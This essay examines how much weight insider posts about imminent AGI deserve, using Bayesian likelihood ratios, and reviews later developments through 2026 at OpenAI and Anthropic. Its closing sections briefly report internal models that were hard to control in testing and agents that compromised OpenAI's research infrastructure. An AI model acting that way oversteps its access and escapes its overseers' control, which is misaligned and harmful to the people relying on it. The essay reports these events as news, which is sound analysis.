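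The denial changed little among people who already took the risks of advanced AI seriously. Mowshowitz wrote on 23 January that he had adjusted his expectations "a little bit" and presumed he was not among those who needed to cut them drastically. Janus, a pseudonymous writer known for close observation of language models, ignored the staff's posts. Janus thought that people who had really encountered something unprecedented would describe it, whereas OpenAI's researchers merely reflected the public's hype back at it. When others took this to mean that nothing was happening at OpenAI, Janus replied that the posts only made it seem that way.

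The wider talk of AGI also continued. The same week, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, told CNBC that he was more confident than ever that "we are very close to powerful capabilities". Andrew Curran relayed the remark in a post that Mowshowitz reprinted, and thought it should be taken seriously coming from Amodei.

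## What the posts were worth as evidence

Altman's denial of the rumour settled whether OpenAI had built AGI, at least for people who trusted him. It was harder for someone reading McAleer's sentence on 3 January to decide how far a hint from inside a laboratory should change anyone's mind.

Probability theory has a standard way to answer it. Start with the odds you would have given, before seeing the post, that the laboratory was hiding a breakthrough. Then estimate how likely such a post would be if the breakthrough were real, and how likely if it were not. The first figure divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem gives the new odds:

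posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a hidden breakthrough is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Also suppose that excited posts are 90% likely if there is a breakthrough and 60% likely if there is none, since people at AI companies are often excited. The posts are then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if there is a breakthrough, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 99 and the probability to about 1.5%.

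With the same numbers, silence would have been stronger evidence than excitement. Staff would stay quiet 10% of the time if they had a breakthrough and 40% of the time if they did not. That ratio of one quarter would cut the probability of a breakthrough to about 0.25%.

### Ten posts with one cause

If a reader applied the ratio once for each of ten excited posts, the odds would rise to 58 to 99, since 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, and the probability would rise to about 37%. Many people on X seem to have reasoned roughly this way in January 2025, as each new remark appeared to confirm the last.

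Multiplying the ratios works only if the posts are independent, meaning that once you know whether there is a breakthrough, one person's post doesn't help you predict another's. The January posts weren't independent, because everyone who wrote them had just seen the o3 results. In the extreme case, a shared mood makes either all ten people post or none of them, so the ten posts together have the same ratio as a single post, 1.5, and the probability stays at 1.5%. The truth was probably between the two figures, but much closer to the lower one.

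The o3 results were also public, so readers already knew of a good reason for excitement. If o3 alone made excited posts 85% likely, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.06 and the posts barely change the probability.

Posts that spread because they are striking have another problem. If 500 employees each have a 1% chance of posting something cryptic in an ordinary fortnight, the chance that at least one of them does so is over 99%, even without a breakthrough. The existence of a viral hint is therefore almost worthless as evidence, though an unusual remark from one particular person could still mean something.

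A post can be strong evidence even if most researchers with a real result wouldn't write it. Suppose a named researcher announces a specific result that outsiders can test. Perhaps only 20% of researchers with such a result would announce it early, but only 0.1% of those without one would. The announcement is then 200 times as likely if the result is real, which is enough to raise a probability of 1% to about 67%.

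### Access and motives

Kilpatrick and McAleer both posted under their own names and had the jobs they appeared to have, which makes their posts much better evidence than those from anonymous accounts. McAleer may also have seen unreleased models, but that matters only if the post drew on them, and nothing in McAleer's sentence indicates that it did. Kilpatrick, who worked at Google, was discussing another company's strategy and gave public reasons for his view.

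OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, so they get richer when investors value the company more highly. Excitement also helps with recruiting, since many researchers want to work wherever the next breakthrough will be. These incentives give even sincerely hopeful employees more reason to post, which makes excited posts more common even when there is no breakthrough. This applies less to Kilpatrick, who had little to gain from praising a competitor's plan.

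People are more believable when a false statement would damage their reputation. McAleer risked little, because his post was half a joke and gave no deadline. Brown risked more when he wrote under his own name that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence. His colleagues would have known if that was false, and he was discouraging excitement that stood to benefit his employer.

Insiders also share selectively, and the result is not always hype. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that it was plausible the company had exceeded it. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers of the public version could not have known how close it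 was to two.

Even sincere impressions can be unreliable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had made them 19% slower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about another staff survey and asks Anthropic to publish the question and how long people spent answering it.

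If employees struggle to judge their own productivity, they may well do worse at judging how close the field is to superintelligence.

### The cost of false alarms

Ruthenis advised readers who had been alarmed by Branwen's comment to stop believing that leaks had already confirmed the technical argument about what o1-style training might achieve. They could still take the argument itself seriously, which he found "plausible and compelling". This is sound advice, because the argument never depended on the leaks.

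He also relayed Yudkowsky's point that false alarms teach people to ignore real ones. In the earlier example, each false alarm is a case of excitement without a breakthrough, so a sensible reader raises the 60% figure, which moves the likelihood ratio closer to one. Whatever people at OpenAI want, after enough false alarms the same sort of post should change nobody's mind, even when its author is telling the truth.

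Ruthenis had briefly believed that something might be happening, and resolved never again to pay attention to what went viral on Twitter. That is reasonable for one person trying to save time, but if everyone did the same, an employee who posted a true warning there under a pseudonym would have no audience. The employee would need to offer something an impostor could not, such as a document or a reproducible result.

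### Superintelligence within weeks

The supposed insiders' most extreme claim, that superintelligence was possible in "weeks, not years", was also the easiest to check. On 23 January OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to American subscribers paying $200 a month. It released o3-mini on 31 January and deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February. GPT-4.5, a very large language model but not a reasoning model like o1, followed on 27 February.

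None of these was superintelligent. OpenAI reported that the model behind Operator completed 38% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use on which people complete 72%. The launches do fit the mildest prediction in the Axios column, that an announcement about agents would come within weeks.

According to the accounts, nothing would be released until 2026. That year is now almost over. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, which it would hardly have needed if it had had superintelligence since January 2025.

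### Better reasoning models

Kilpatrick's reason for optimism, that scaling test-time compute was working, has held up much better. In 2026 OpenAI reported progress on problems that specialists had struggled with for years. The problems were in geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve.

On 6 October the company published mathematical results produced by one of its internal models, with many of the proofs also written in a form that a computer can check. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), it withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised fourteen others. These mistakes were in research mathematics, whereas o1 had made mistakes on competition questions when researchers renamed the variables.

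ARC Prize had meanwhile introduced a third version of its benchmark, which puts the player in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. A long game can exceed a model's context window, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 scored higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history.

These results do not isolate the effect of test-time compute, since companies also improved their models in other ways. They also come from fields with right answers, where even sceptics of Branwen's argument expected reasoning models to do well. But they do count against the possibility Branwen had raised that o1-style training would raise scores once, after which progress would return to its usual pace.

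The mood among people who follow AI was a poor guide to its progress. At the end of 2025, Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* described imminent AGI as "out of vogue". Even in 2026, around the launch of GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called recent progress surprisingly slow, though he promised big leaps ahead. Anyone who followed the mood would have raised their expectations in January 2025 and lowered them that December, just before a year of enormous progress.

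### Sutskever's second thoughts

The success of reasoning models did not settle Kilpatrick's larger claim, that a straight shot to superintelligence was becoming more likely. By November 2025 even Sutskever was less committed to the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether his company still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe".

Sutskever still saw merit in working away from the market, where competition forces companies into difficult trade-offs. But he said he might change course because superintelligence could take a long time and because he now saw more value in letting the world encounter powerful AI as it developed. He argued that reading an essay about what AI will do cannot compare with seeing an AI do it. Even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the choice was what to release first.

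He also described a superintelligence that would be like a brilliant 15-year-old who knew little but could learn any job. That is a different target from a system that already outperforms people in nearly every field, and a company might reach one well before the other.

Sutskever thought that most people who work on AI cannot really imagine what much more powerful systems will be like, because those systems are too different from what they see every day. If he was right, working at an AI lab gives someone better information about the next model than about superintelligence.

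### Whether anyone knew how to build it

Nobody can check McAleer's claim as he worded it, because he set no date and did not say what would count as superintelligence or as knowing how to create it. If a laboratory builds superintelligence in 2030, he could say that researchers had understood the method all along. He could also defend the claim if every laboratory fails, by saying that the method was right but the engineering was too hard.

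The nearest thing to a test of the posts is OpenAI's progress in automating its own research, which is how many people there expect to reach superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company had met its research-intern goal, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's target for a more complete automated AI researcher is March 2028.

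In November the company published a second report under the same main title, with more figures. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents independently completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed what they delegated in the meantime, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

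The agents' performance was also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. They sampled ideas from the work behind GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

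This is progress along the route that OpenAI's staff seem to have had in mind, and it makes their confidence look better founded than it did in early 2025. It does not show that they already had a complete method. In the September report, the company wrote, "We do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement with aligned systems, meaning ones that reliably do what people intend. A person could know how to create superintelligence without knowing how to do it safely, but a safety researcher like McAleer is mainly concerned with doing it safely.

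### Claims that outsiders could check

In October 2025 OpenAI staff made a claim, discredited within days, about problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of them still unsolved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the claim grew. After a fairly modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

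Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* On Bloom's site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, which was useful but far from solving the problems. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and colleagues who had spread the claim apologised.

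The mistake resembles the one in January, when people repeated a remark without its qualification. Weil's version was false, which made it worse than a vaguepost in that respect. But he had named a number of problems from a public list, so Bloom could correct him almost at once, which no one could do for McAleer. The Decoder also noted that Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, had known what GPT-5 contributed and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

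Less than three weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The November forecast had been too cautious, after the company had claimed too much in October. Readers could discover both errors because the statements were specific enough to check.

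### Evidence from inside the companies

Outsiders can also learn about unreleased work by sending someone into the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August 2026, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's central measurement put the pace at 1.9 times what it had been, though anything from 1.5 to 2.8 times fell within the 95% confidence interval, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

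Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore still have to trust somebody, but they know who looked, for how long and how uncertain the answer is, and METR had no equity in Anthropic to protect. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in a separate review published the same day, finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

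Later that month, the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to describe the fears of staff at both companies. According to a summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described internal models far more capable than any public one and sometimes impossible to control even in testing. Staff were debating whether to keep future models internal, sell narrower products or stop training more powerful ones.

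This looks similar to the January 2025 Axios column, in which unnamed employees were "jazzed and spooked". Two dozen people at two companies may be reacting to the same few incidents, so counting them may overstate the evidence. Describing a model as "too powerful to release" can also serve as advertising.

There are better reasons to believe it this time. The reporter knew who the sources were, and many of them were arguing that their employers should not sell their best products. Pachocki had already argued something similar under his own name in September. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

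OpenAI had also acted on its concerns. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company gave up less than it might seem, at least when it restricted its Astra model again in August, because researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline.
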